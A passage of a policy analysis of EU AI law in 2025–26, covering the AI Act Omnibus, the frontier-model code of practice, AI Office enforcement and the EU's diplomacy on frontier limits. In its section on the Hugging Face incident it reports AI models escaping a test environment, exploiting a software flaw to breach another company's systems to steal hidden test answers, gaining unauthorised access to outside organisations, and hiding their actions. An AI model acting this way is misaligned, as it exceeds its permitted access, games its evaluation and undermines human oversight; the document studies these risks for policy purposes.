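The case that the Omnibus was deregulation rests partly on what its supporters said. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed by several industry associations, quoted the Commission's promise of measures to "radically lighten the regulatory load". When the governments adopted the law, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, Marilena Raouna, called it "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release that the EU's diplomatic service republished. The release also contains the clearest official link between the Draghi report and the Omnibus. It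 traces the simplification agenda to October 2024, when the European Council called for action on the reports by Draghi and by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. A month later, in Budapest, leaders called for a "simplification revolution".

The Commission's assurances are also open to doubt. It said its amendments would not affect which systems are regulated or the substance of their requirements, yet it proposed to delete a registration duty and end companies' duty to train staff. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that experts and members of Parliament regretted the "rowback" on rules adopted only a year earlier.

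The two readings are compatible because they fit different stages and parts of the law. The proposal was more deregulatory than the final text. In the final text, the delay for stand-alone systems is mostly repair, since it responded to a real problem and kept the requirements. The treatment of machinery and the lighter duties on staff training are better described as modest deregulation. Neither reading depends on the rules for the most capable models, because lawmakers did not change their substance or dates.

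### What the votes can show about limits abroad

The Omnibus is indirect evidence of the EU's foreign policy. Its legal basis is the treaty article on the internal market, and it regulates what companies may sell and use in the EU. A treaty on frontier AI would need a separate procedure.

The single vote on the final package also does not show which parts members supported. A Green member who voted yes may have wanted the ban on sexual images, the fixed dates or an end to the uncertainty before August. Belgium is an exception because it explained its vote and made its support for simplification conditional on a prohibition.

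Lawmakers amended the AI Act without adding any ban on frontier capabilities. Negotiators settled the text on 7 May, before the summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped their environments, so the omission does not show that lawmakers would refuse such a ban now. After a scandal made the harm visible, the sexual-image ban went from Parliament's amendment to law in four months. An incident involving a frontier model could create similar pressure, but the resulting rule would apply only to the EU market, and other governments could ignore it.

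The legislation suggests that the EU would find it hardest to champion limits that burden its own industry. Lawmakers added bans where European industry had little to lose, and granted delay or relief where manufacturers and small companies faced real costs. If that pattern carried over to diplomacy, the EU would accept a limit on training the most powerful models while it mainly restricted American and Chinese developers. Support would weaken once European manufacturers believed that the limit was keeping better tools from them.

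## Whether the rules for the most powerful models were weakened

The AI Omnibus did not change the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. If the competitiveness turn weakened these rules, it did so through the code of practice that spells them out or through the AI Office's enforcement. Drafters narrowed the code, mainly on discrimination and fundamental rights, but kept its provisions on loss of control. The AI Office has enforced the rules cautiously, though it has had the power to do so for only four months.

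### What the Act requires

Lawmakers meant the systemic-risk category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses its threshold of 10^25 computing operations as a stand-in. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach that total in about 23 days.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan in advance how much computing power they will use, so the duty to notify can begin before training ends. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

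Article 55 then requires providers to test the model, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. Providers must also protect the model and the computers that house it against intruders. A thief who copied a model could remove its safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy.

Lawmakers left the details, such as which tests are good enough, to codes of practice.

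### What the code adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. According to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026), outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code.

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework explaining how it will find, measure and reduce systemic risks. It must always assess four of them:

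- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and models that create or improve other models on their own.

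For each risk, the company sets criteria for what it will accept, usually by defining tiers of capability and leaving a safety margin. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or holding the model back, then reassess the risks before continuing. If the model is already on sale, the company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

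This is the closest thing in the EU's rules to a red line for frontier AI, and it applies during development as well as at release, but each company decides where that line is. Suppose one developer stops at a model that could help a trained biologist make a weapon, while another stops only at a model that could guide a novice. Both could follow their own frameworks, yet only the second would release a model that could help the biologist but not the novice. The AI Office can challenge a lax framework because companies still have a legal duty to reduce systemic risks, but it would have to do so case by case.

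The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Before releasing a model, a signatory must normally test it and also bring in independent evaluators. It can skip the independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. Its security measures must cover the possibility that a model copies itself out of the company's systems.

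### How the code changed, and who signed

The first draft of the code, published in November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk, and the final code kept four. The other two were large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final code treats automated AI research as a source of loss of control. It does not require every signatory to assess discrimination, but signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

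Negotiators of the Act opposed the change, including Brando Benifei, who had steered it through Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the national governments during Spain's Council presidency. In March 2025 they protested that the third draft made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) urged the commissioner to reject any code that did not protect society against such risks.

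Companies complained that the code was too strict. Google signed but warned that it could slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta, by Bertuzzi's account the notable exception among leading Western developers, refused to sign any of it, and its lobbyist Joel Kaplan said the code went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show compliance in some other way.

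The narrowing came during the competitiveness turn and may be partly a result of it. Drafters may also have thought that other parts of the Act dealt better with discrimination. Either way, the provisions that matter most for catastrophic risk survived. xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the rest, which suggests that companies found some other part of the code harder to accept than the provisions on loss of control.

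### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, including its flagship, Sol, in a supposedly secure environment. The models escaped it, exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own test, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue had at first suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated. In a separate case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

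The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, examined the Hugging Face breach in September. It concluded that OpenAI's case had combined three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable agents could be stopped.

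The code makes loss of control a compulsory subject of risk assessment, and the incident closely resembles what that requirement was meant to cover. It is less clear whether the AI Act covers the incident, because the models were being tested at the time.

### Why testing may fall outside the Act

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the EU market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers say this puts such testing outside the Act. The recitals also suggest that the model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

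The Commission disagrees. On 9 October Virkkunen said in an interview that the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models", as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported. The text gives that reading some support:

- Article 55 mentions risks that come from a model's development, not just its release and use.
- A provider may have to notify the Commission while a model is still in training.
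- The exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, the exemption may not apply to it.
- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside Hugging Face's systems was acting in the real world.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these models to leave the laboratory. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four arguments that the Act covers a related case, models that a company uses only internally, and tests those arguments against the research exemptions. So the legal uncertainty was known seven months before the incident.

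The AI Office can avoid deciding for now whether the rules cover testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell powerful models in the EU, so it can ask how they contain and monitor those models, and their answers will largely describe practices that also apply in testing. But if the Commission fined a company over an escape during testing, the company could argue in court that the rules don't apply there. Enforcing the rules would be even harder against a developer that kept its most dangerous model in-house and sold nothing in Europe.

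The exemption behind this gap was already in the Act that lawmakers adopted in 2024, before the Draghi report. They included it to protect research and innovation, so the wish to avoid burdening developers predates the competitiveness turn.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year that the Act's duties applied to model providers, the Commission could not punish violations. That year ended on 2 August 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that the Commission has since been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that officials may examine how a model works and question a company's staff, and that employees can report suspected violations through confidential channels.

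The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That is less than half the maximum for a prohibited practice. Providers of these models may care more about losing the EU market than about the fine.

The table lists the Commission's powers in rough order of severity, with the use it had publicly made of each by late November.

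| Step | What it involves | Publicly reported use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue | Talks with a provider before any formal step | Yes, with several providers |
| Request for information | Formal questions, with possible fines for false or missing answers | Yes, from 24 August |
| Evaluation | Officials or outside experts test the model | None |
| Risk reduction | The Commission asks the provider to add safeguards | None |
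| Market measures | The Commission asks the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None, though a spokesperson raised the possibility |
| Fine | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | None |

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after gaining its powers, and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found supervision very cooperative until then. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

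The Commission's tone hardened in September. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the briefing, the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

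OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and self-improving AI. The panel then contributed its own questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, explain whether the EU was affected, and list what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

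If a company answers these questions honestly, the AI Office will learn about escapes that never made the news. But the Office depends on the company's own account until it tests a model or checks records itself.

### Critics of the AI Office

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's political group, criticised the AI Office's "lack of capacities" when its powers took effect. He hoped it would not "waste their energy on niche concerns" and would follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. Voss did not tell Bertuzzi which concerns he considered niche, so his remarks are good evidence that a leading centre-right lawmaker thought the Office too small, but they are not a call for tougher enforcement against frontier models. A small office that took his advice might do less about loss of control.

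Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, similarly warned the Commission against spending its enforcement resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control, at the expense of fundamental rights. In November, members of the forum that advises the Commission on the Act elected her as one of its two chairs. The AI Office is therefore under pressure from the centre-right and rights groups to look beyond frontier risks, while AI safety groups want it to do more about them.

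In November, the safety groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised an open letter to the European Council, joined by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. They asked the EU's leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its information requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and said the EU should therefore be able to check claims about computing power and test results. According to Uuk's summary, they expected these measures to benefit European companies.

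The signatories addressed national leaders, who cannot enforce the Act but influence the EU budget, which determines how many experts the AI Office can hire.

The Commission has responded to such criticism by saying that full enforcement is already under way. "The AI Act is fully enforced," Regnier said in September, and in Dublin in October Virkkunen said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps". The two sides seem to mean different things by full enforcement. Regnier meant that the rules and powers apply, whereas the signatories want the Commission to use the stronger powers.

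### Why enforcement has been cautious

Competitiveness worries are one possible explanation for this caution. European companies use American models, so withdrawing one would disrupt them as well as its maker. Industry pressure has also continued. In October, 59 entrepreneurs, scientists and other leaders signed The54's open letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), whose first priority was "Simplification over Suffocation". The AI Office itself promotes AI as well as regulating it. Its November briefing to the advisory forum covered both enforcement and innovation, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

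But the Commission's actions since August don't fit this explanation well. If it had put growth ahead of frontier safety, it could easily have accepted the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. Instead, it rejected them as insufficient, sent formal requests and talked publicly about recalls. Whether it would be as firm with a European developer is unknown, since none is known to have had a comparable incident.

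A lack of staff and expertise explains more. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff in July, according to The Next Web, and must supervise some of the world's richest companies. Those companies also compete with the Commission for specialists. Bertuzzi reports that the Commission is turning to its scientific panel and to specialised safety firms for help. The panel's experts can suggest questions and warn of risks, but most have full-time jobs at universities. Such a shortage would produce roughly what has happened so far, since officials can draft a questionnaire in days but need scarce skills and equipment to test a frontier model.

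Understaffing depends partly on politics, though, because governments and Parliament choose how much to spend on supervision, and the same budget pays for gigafactories. If the competitiveness turn keeps the AI Office small, it could weaken enforcement without any change to the rules. There is little evidence on how the Office's budget would have developed without the turn.

The novelty of the rules also explains much of why the Commission has issued no fine within four months. No regulator had enforced rules like these before, scientists disagree on how to prevent large-scale harm from AI, and the legal dispute over testing gives officials a reason to build their case carefully. The Commission has been slow under other digital laws too. It sent X, Elon Musk's social network, its first formal request under the Digital Services Act in October 2023 and fined the company in December 2025, so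 four months without a fine is normal by comparison. But a model can do harm much faster than a two-year investigation can stop it, so a normal pace may still be too slow for frontier AI.

Fear of US retaliation is separate from all three, although people often group it with competitiveness. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the Omnibus through Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. That fear would barely affect requests for information, which put little burden on the companies, and would matter most in decisions on a fine or a withdrawal. If the companies' answers again prove insufficient, a shortage of experts would probably keep the Commission from evaluating their models. Fear of retaliation would be the likelier reason if the Commission completed an evaluation, found serious risks and then took no action.

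## The EU's record on international AI limits to August 2026

The Commission can restrict models sold in Europe, but only an agreement with other governments could limit what developers build in the United States or China. From 2023 to August 2026, the EU endorsed several declarations on AI and signed one binding treaty. None of these legally banned a frontier capability or behaviour, and no EU institution appears to have proposed such a ban before or during the competitiveness turn.

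### Before the turn

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to developing the most powerful models. Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the AI Act replied the next month. They shared some of the letter's concerns but asked for "preliminary rules" on developing and deploying powerful general-purpose AI. They also wanted US President Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene a summit, according to Inquirer's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI*.

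Agence Europe reported that by July the Commission was aiming for a "global deal for AI". The ideas von der Leyen presented that September included minimum standards and a scientific panel, but no ban.

The EU joined four international texts on AI before Draghi published his report:

- The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, tells developers of advanced AI not to build or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. It is voluntary, and each company judges for itself what counts as substantial.
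- The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm and promised cooperation.
- At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the EU and more than two dozen countries agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. One of their examples was a model able to evade human oversight.
- The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The Commission signed it for the EU on 5 September, four days before the Draghi report came out.

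The convention is the first binding treaty devoted to AI, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, and gives governments more freedom in how they address other companies. Each party must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but the convention itself bans nothing, and it covers uses of AI rather than capabilities.

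The Seoul agreement was the closest the EU came to discussing red lines with other governments. A developer could lawfully cross a threshold for severe risk by adding safeguards, so the threshold isn't a red line, but governments would need such a threshold before they could agree on a ban.

Parliament had already called, in September 2018, for negotiations on an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The request did not concern frontier AI, since a small, specialised model could power such a weapon, but it does show that an EU institution was willing to campaign for a worldwide ban on a technology it considered unacceptable.

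### The Paris statement

The governments at Seoul hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The statement the EU signed there contained none and dealt mainly with access to AI, trust, market concentration and energy use.

China and India signed as well. The United States refused, at the same summit where Vance criticised European regulation (DENIC, *Developments in the internet governance environment in February 2026*, 2026). Britain also declined, complaining that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. Britain may have had other reasons, such as staying close to Washington, but the criticism was fair. The summit series had begun with catastrophic risk, and this statement barely mentioned it.

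Because France hosted the summit, the statement is better evidence of French priorities than of the Commission's. But in her speech there, von der Leyen did not ask for the missing thresholds either.

### Two public appeals for a ban

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) warned that risks such as engineered pandemics and large-scale disinformation would escalate unless governments adopted binding international rules. The call urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

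More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations supported the appeal, according to *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* (Armangau, 2025). They left the choice of red lines to governments, but suggested banning AI systems from launching nuclear attacks, conducting mass surveillance or impersonating humans. They welcomed the EU's AI law but argued that separate national and European rules could not control a technology that crosses borders. Enrico Letta and two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit any EU institution.

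Three days later, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, spoke for the EU and its member states at a UN meeting in New York. She welcomed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and offered to share the EU's experience with the AI Act. The text published by Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), does not mention red lines.

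That omission means little by itself, because all 27 governments must be able to support such a statement, and three days was hardly enough time to agree on a new position. But the governments had had months to consider the appeal by the time the EU made four more statements about the UN bodies between April and July 2026, and none of these mentioned the appeal or asked for red lines.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more radical appeal for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks, according to DDG's *The “Statement on Superintelligence” by the Future of Life Institute (October 2025)* (2025). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Unlike most of the red lines suggested in September,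 the ban would apply during development, before anyone could misuse the system. Web searches found no reply from the Commission to either appeal.

Within three weeks, von der Leyen faced criticism from the opposite direction. More than 70 AI scientists asked her to withdraw a May 2025 statement that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They accused her of repeating technology companies' marketing claims. The National's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025) covered the dispute alongside the petition. Officials could have cited this disagreement among experts to avoid the question of a ban, though nobody at the Commission appears to have done so publicly.

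### What the Commission and Parliament said to each other

Members of Parliament can ask the Commission directly whether it supports a ban, so its answers would be good evidence. Web searches found only one relevant answer, about models that generate sexual deepfakes. Four members of the European People's Party had raised the question while the EU's institutions were debating a ban. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that existing laws, beginning with the Digital Services Act, were already enough to secure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, but lawmakers still added a ban.

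The searches found no answer about red lines or superintelligence. They did not cover Parliament's own register of written questions, which may contain one.

The Commission responded in much the same way in May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical asking the world's governments to set stricter limits on AI. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission fully shared the Pope's vision and that an effective legal framework "is already a reality" in Europe, as Dell'Omodarme (2026) reports in *The EU responds to the Pope’s call on AI*. One of his examples was protection from nudifier apps, which the Commission had not originally proposed to ban. Regnier's answer covered only EU law and did not say that the Commission would ask other governments to adopt similar limits.

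Some members of Parliament went much further at a meeting in Brussels in late February 2026, where Stuart Russell warned that the world was on course to lose control of AI. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, said political momentum was "gathering towards a moratorium on AI development", and the Czech member Ondřej Kolář said something terrible might happen if the pace of development was not regulated. This account comes from PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt and helped to make the case at the meeting, so it may exaggerate how widely members shared these views.

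A debate in the full Parliament on 19 May is better evidence of what the political groups wanted. It concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers. Most speakers called for European models, computing power and cyber defences. Elena Kountoura, a Greek member of The Left, said that models able to attack computer systems must not be freely accessible without supervision. But the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová wanted the EU to obtain access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", as Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reports.

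Even the two members who had signed the Global Call spoke mainly about European strength. Benifei said Europe needed "equivalent firepower", and Lagodinsky asked for a European AI defence shield. Both could still support red lines, since a politician can want a worldwide ban and prepare for a world without one. But Parliament was probably far from demanding a ban if its strongest supporters of one didn't raise it in a debate about a dangerous frontier model. Virkkunen told members that current law already provided the tools to address the risks and that the EU must now implement it fully, though the Commission was prepared to consider more.

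The next day, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and trade by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions. The summary in *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (European Parliament, 2026) begins with how AI can speed up exports and cut companies' compliance costs. The preamble (European Parliament, 2026) cites the Draghi report. A resolution on AI and trade does not show Parliament's view on frontier limits, and the searches found no resolution that addressed them directly.

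In June, the *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026) asked Parliament's leaders for a permanent committee on AI and robotics. It discusses the possible development of superintelligence, but compares the competition over AI to past contests for "strategic supremacy" and describes Europe's lag as a strategic weakness. Such a committee could give frontier risk a regular place on Parliament's agenda, but concern about superintelligence doesn't always lead to support for a ban, and may lead to support for building it in Europe.

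### New Delhi

The summit series continued in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, had endorsed the final declaration when it appeared. The number later reached 91, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, which describes the text as voluntary and non-binding. The declaration covers topics including social inclusion, skills and AI's energy use.

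The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that national governments received the text about a week before the summit, so that the Commission could endorse it for the whole EU. The declaration went through the governments even though it has no legal force. This makes omissions from such texts hard to interpret, because the Commission may have wanted stronger language and failed to get it.

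The United States signed this declaration after refusing to sign in Paris, but the text did not mention the UN's work on AI, which the EU supported. DENIC reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, used the summit to oppose the UN's planned Global Dialogue. PauseAI quotes him as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Any declaration the United States would sign was therefore likely to be weak, whatever the EU wanted.

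The Commission used the occasion to promote European AI. In its press release, it invited companies and researchers to join an expert forum on frontier AI, which would map existing work in the EU and identify opportunities and challenges (European Commission, 2026).

### The United Nations

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*. Spain, an EU member, had led the process with Costa Rica. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss it, but neither can set rules.

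The EU made its strongest request for limits on 14 May 2026, when governments were discussing what the first dialogue should cover. In EEAS's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), it asked for a baseline of "shared binding principles and guardrails, notably international human rights law". Unlike the voluntary Hiroshima code, this baseline would have legal force. But the EU did not name any AI capability or behaviour that the principles should forbid, and human rights law already binds governments, so they could arguably have met most of the request without accepting any new rule.

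The same statement includes two ideas that would help with limits on frontier AI. The EU argued that trust in AI should not depend on companies' self-assessments, and asked for shared audit methods so that others could check. A ban on a dangerous capability would need something similar, because governments would have to detect violations. The EU also warned that companies might move to wherever the rules are weakest if national rules differ, especially where the risks are systemic. This is close to the argument that a common rule removes the disadvantage of acting alone.

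In June the EU asked the panel's chairs which risks they considered "most acute and underappreciated", and suggested nine topics for short reports. EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) includes cybersecurity, malicious use by non-state groups, education, jobs and the environment among the nine, but not loss of control. The EU also asked whether the panel would pay equal attention to industrial AI and other systems that are not language models, noting that many reports concentrate on language models and artificial general intelligence.

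Roberto Viola, the senior Commission official for digital policy, spoke for the EU when the dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. He said frontier AI was reaching capabilities that had been unimaginable only months or even weeks before, and hoped that cooperation would avoid a "race to the bottom". He promoted an "AI-first approach" to boost Europe's competitiveness, according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), but proposed no ban, red line or pause.

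Viola argued that the political debate was running ahead of the evidence and that policy should rest on independent, peer-reviewed findings. That standard is sensible for most AI rules but difficult for a red line on loss of control, because the evidence available in advance would consist of laboratory tests, minor incidents and theory.

Viola's opening statement in July did not repeat the EU's May request for binding principles, perhaps because it was a general statement, whereas in May the EU was proposing topics.

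### Evian and the suspended models

The EU made its most specific proposal on frontier models at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. The G7's digital ministers had met in Paris on 29 May, with the EU taking part (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting*, 2026). In their declaration, the ministers acknowledged that criminals or terrorists could use AI to help develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons (G7, 2026). They promised a "pro-innovation approach" to such risks and praised the voluntary reporting system that grew out of the Hiroshima code.

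On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, so European users lost access without having any say. Euronews reported that Regnier called the security risks a "shared challenge" and said such measures should not discriminate.

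In Evian on 15 June, von der Leyen said the key question was how to introduce new models safely, and compared testing them before release to testing aeroplanes and medical devices. She proposed that the G7 countries exchange information and have their independent evaluators cooperate on models "before their market release" (*Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa*, 2026). She also said that the G7 had to "win the battle of adoption".

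Aviation regulators ground unsafe aeroplanes. If governments treated AI models the same way, failing a test would block a release, which would be a binding limit on frontier AI. Von der Leyen did not say who would set the pass mark or what would happen to a model that failed, and cooperation between evaluators would not by itself stop a release.

She repeated the comparison two days later at a lunch with G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies. Payne and Brice report that she praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly, and argued that both sides would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best models. Her two requests are in tension, because stricter testing would delay some models and the suspension had just shown European companies what losing access was like.

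In their statement on the economy, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and cyber experts to share information. French President Emmanuel Macron listed nine statements the leaders had adopted, none of them specifically on AI governance. He said a group of democracies would work on common standards for frontier models and ministers would meet in September to finish the work (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). He wanted to keep the models out of the hands of authoritarian governments and people who might misuse them.

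This plan would regulate who gets frontier models more than what developers may build. It also excludes China, as Bitter (2026) points out in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. A testing agreement between democracies could still be useful, since the American companies taking part make most of the leading models. But a ban on developing a dangerous system would be hard to sustain if Chinese developers remained free to build it.

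### The record and the three tests

The table shows the results of the tests of legal force, prohibition and frontier scope. For the two public appeals, the tests apply to the agreement the signatories wanted.

| Text or meeting | What the EU did | Legal force | Forbids something | Concerns frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Supported it in the G7 | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
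| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul agreement on thresholds, 2024 | Signed | No | No | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Yes | No | Not specifically |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | No | No | Not specifically |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025–26 | Supported both; asked for binding principles | No | No | In part |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | No reply found | Yes | Yes | Yes |
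| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | No reply found | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | No | No | Not specifically |
| Evian summit, 2026 | Proposed shared testing before release | No | No | Yes |

Only the public appeals called for something that passes all three tests. The EU has no record of refusing a ban proposed by another government, because none of these meetings produced one. Its endorsements are also weak evidence, since it endorsed every intergovernmental text in the table, whether the text dealt with catastrophic risk or with skills and energy use.

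### A retreat, or a position the EU never held

The EU had not been asking for international prohibitions on frontier AI before its competitiveness turn began, so it did not retreat from any. The turn also can't explain why the EU had no such policy earlier.

The case for a retreat is stronger for the steps that might have led to prohibitions. In 2024 the EU agreed to help define thresholds for severe risk, but the statement it signed in 2025 did not include them. Its response to public appeals also changed. Twelve members of Parliament answered the 2023 letter within weeks and asked for a summit, and von der Leyen quoted a later warning in her most important speech of the year. Two members signed the 2025 call for red lines, but no EU institution appears to have answered it.

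The comparison is flawed because in 2023 members of Parliament could respond to a public warning by changing the draft AI Act. By September 2025 the rules for general-purpose models already applied, so officials could answer any appeal by pointing to them, as Regnier and Virkkunen both did in 2026. US hostility to global governance had also made a treaty less likely, so the EU had less reason to pursue one.

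The EU's diplomacy fits better with the hope for European frontier developers, which would lead it to support shared testing and resist caps on training, than with the other two explanations. A jurisdiction with little to lose would have campaigned for worldwide limits, which the EU did not do. One that was only afraid of falling behind would have avoided limits, but the EU asked for binding principles at the UN and shared testing at the G7. Its predicted resistance to caps is untested, since nobody at these meetings asked it to accept one.

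Any retreat had also partly ended before the best-known AI incidents of 2026. In June, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, von der Leyen proposed testing models before release. She was more likely responding to Mythos, which had made European leaders aware of both how dangerous a frontier model could be and how easily they could lose access to one.

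## The EU's position since the AI incidents of summer 2026

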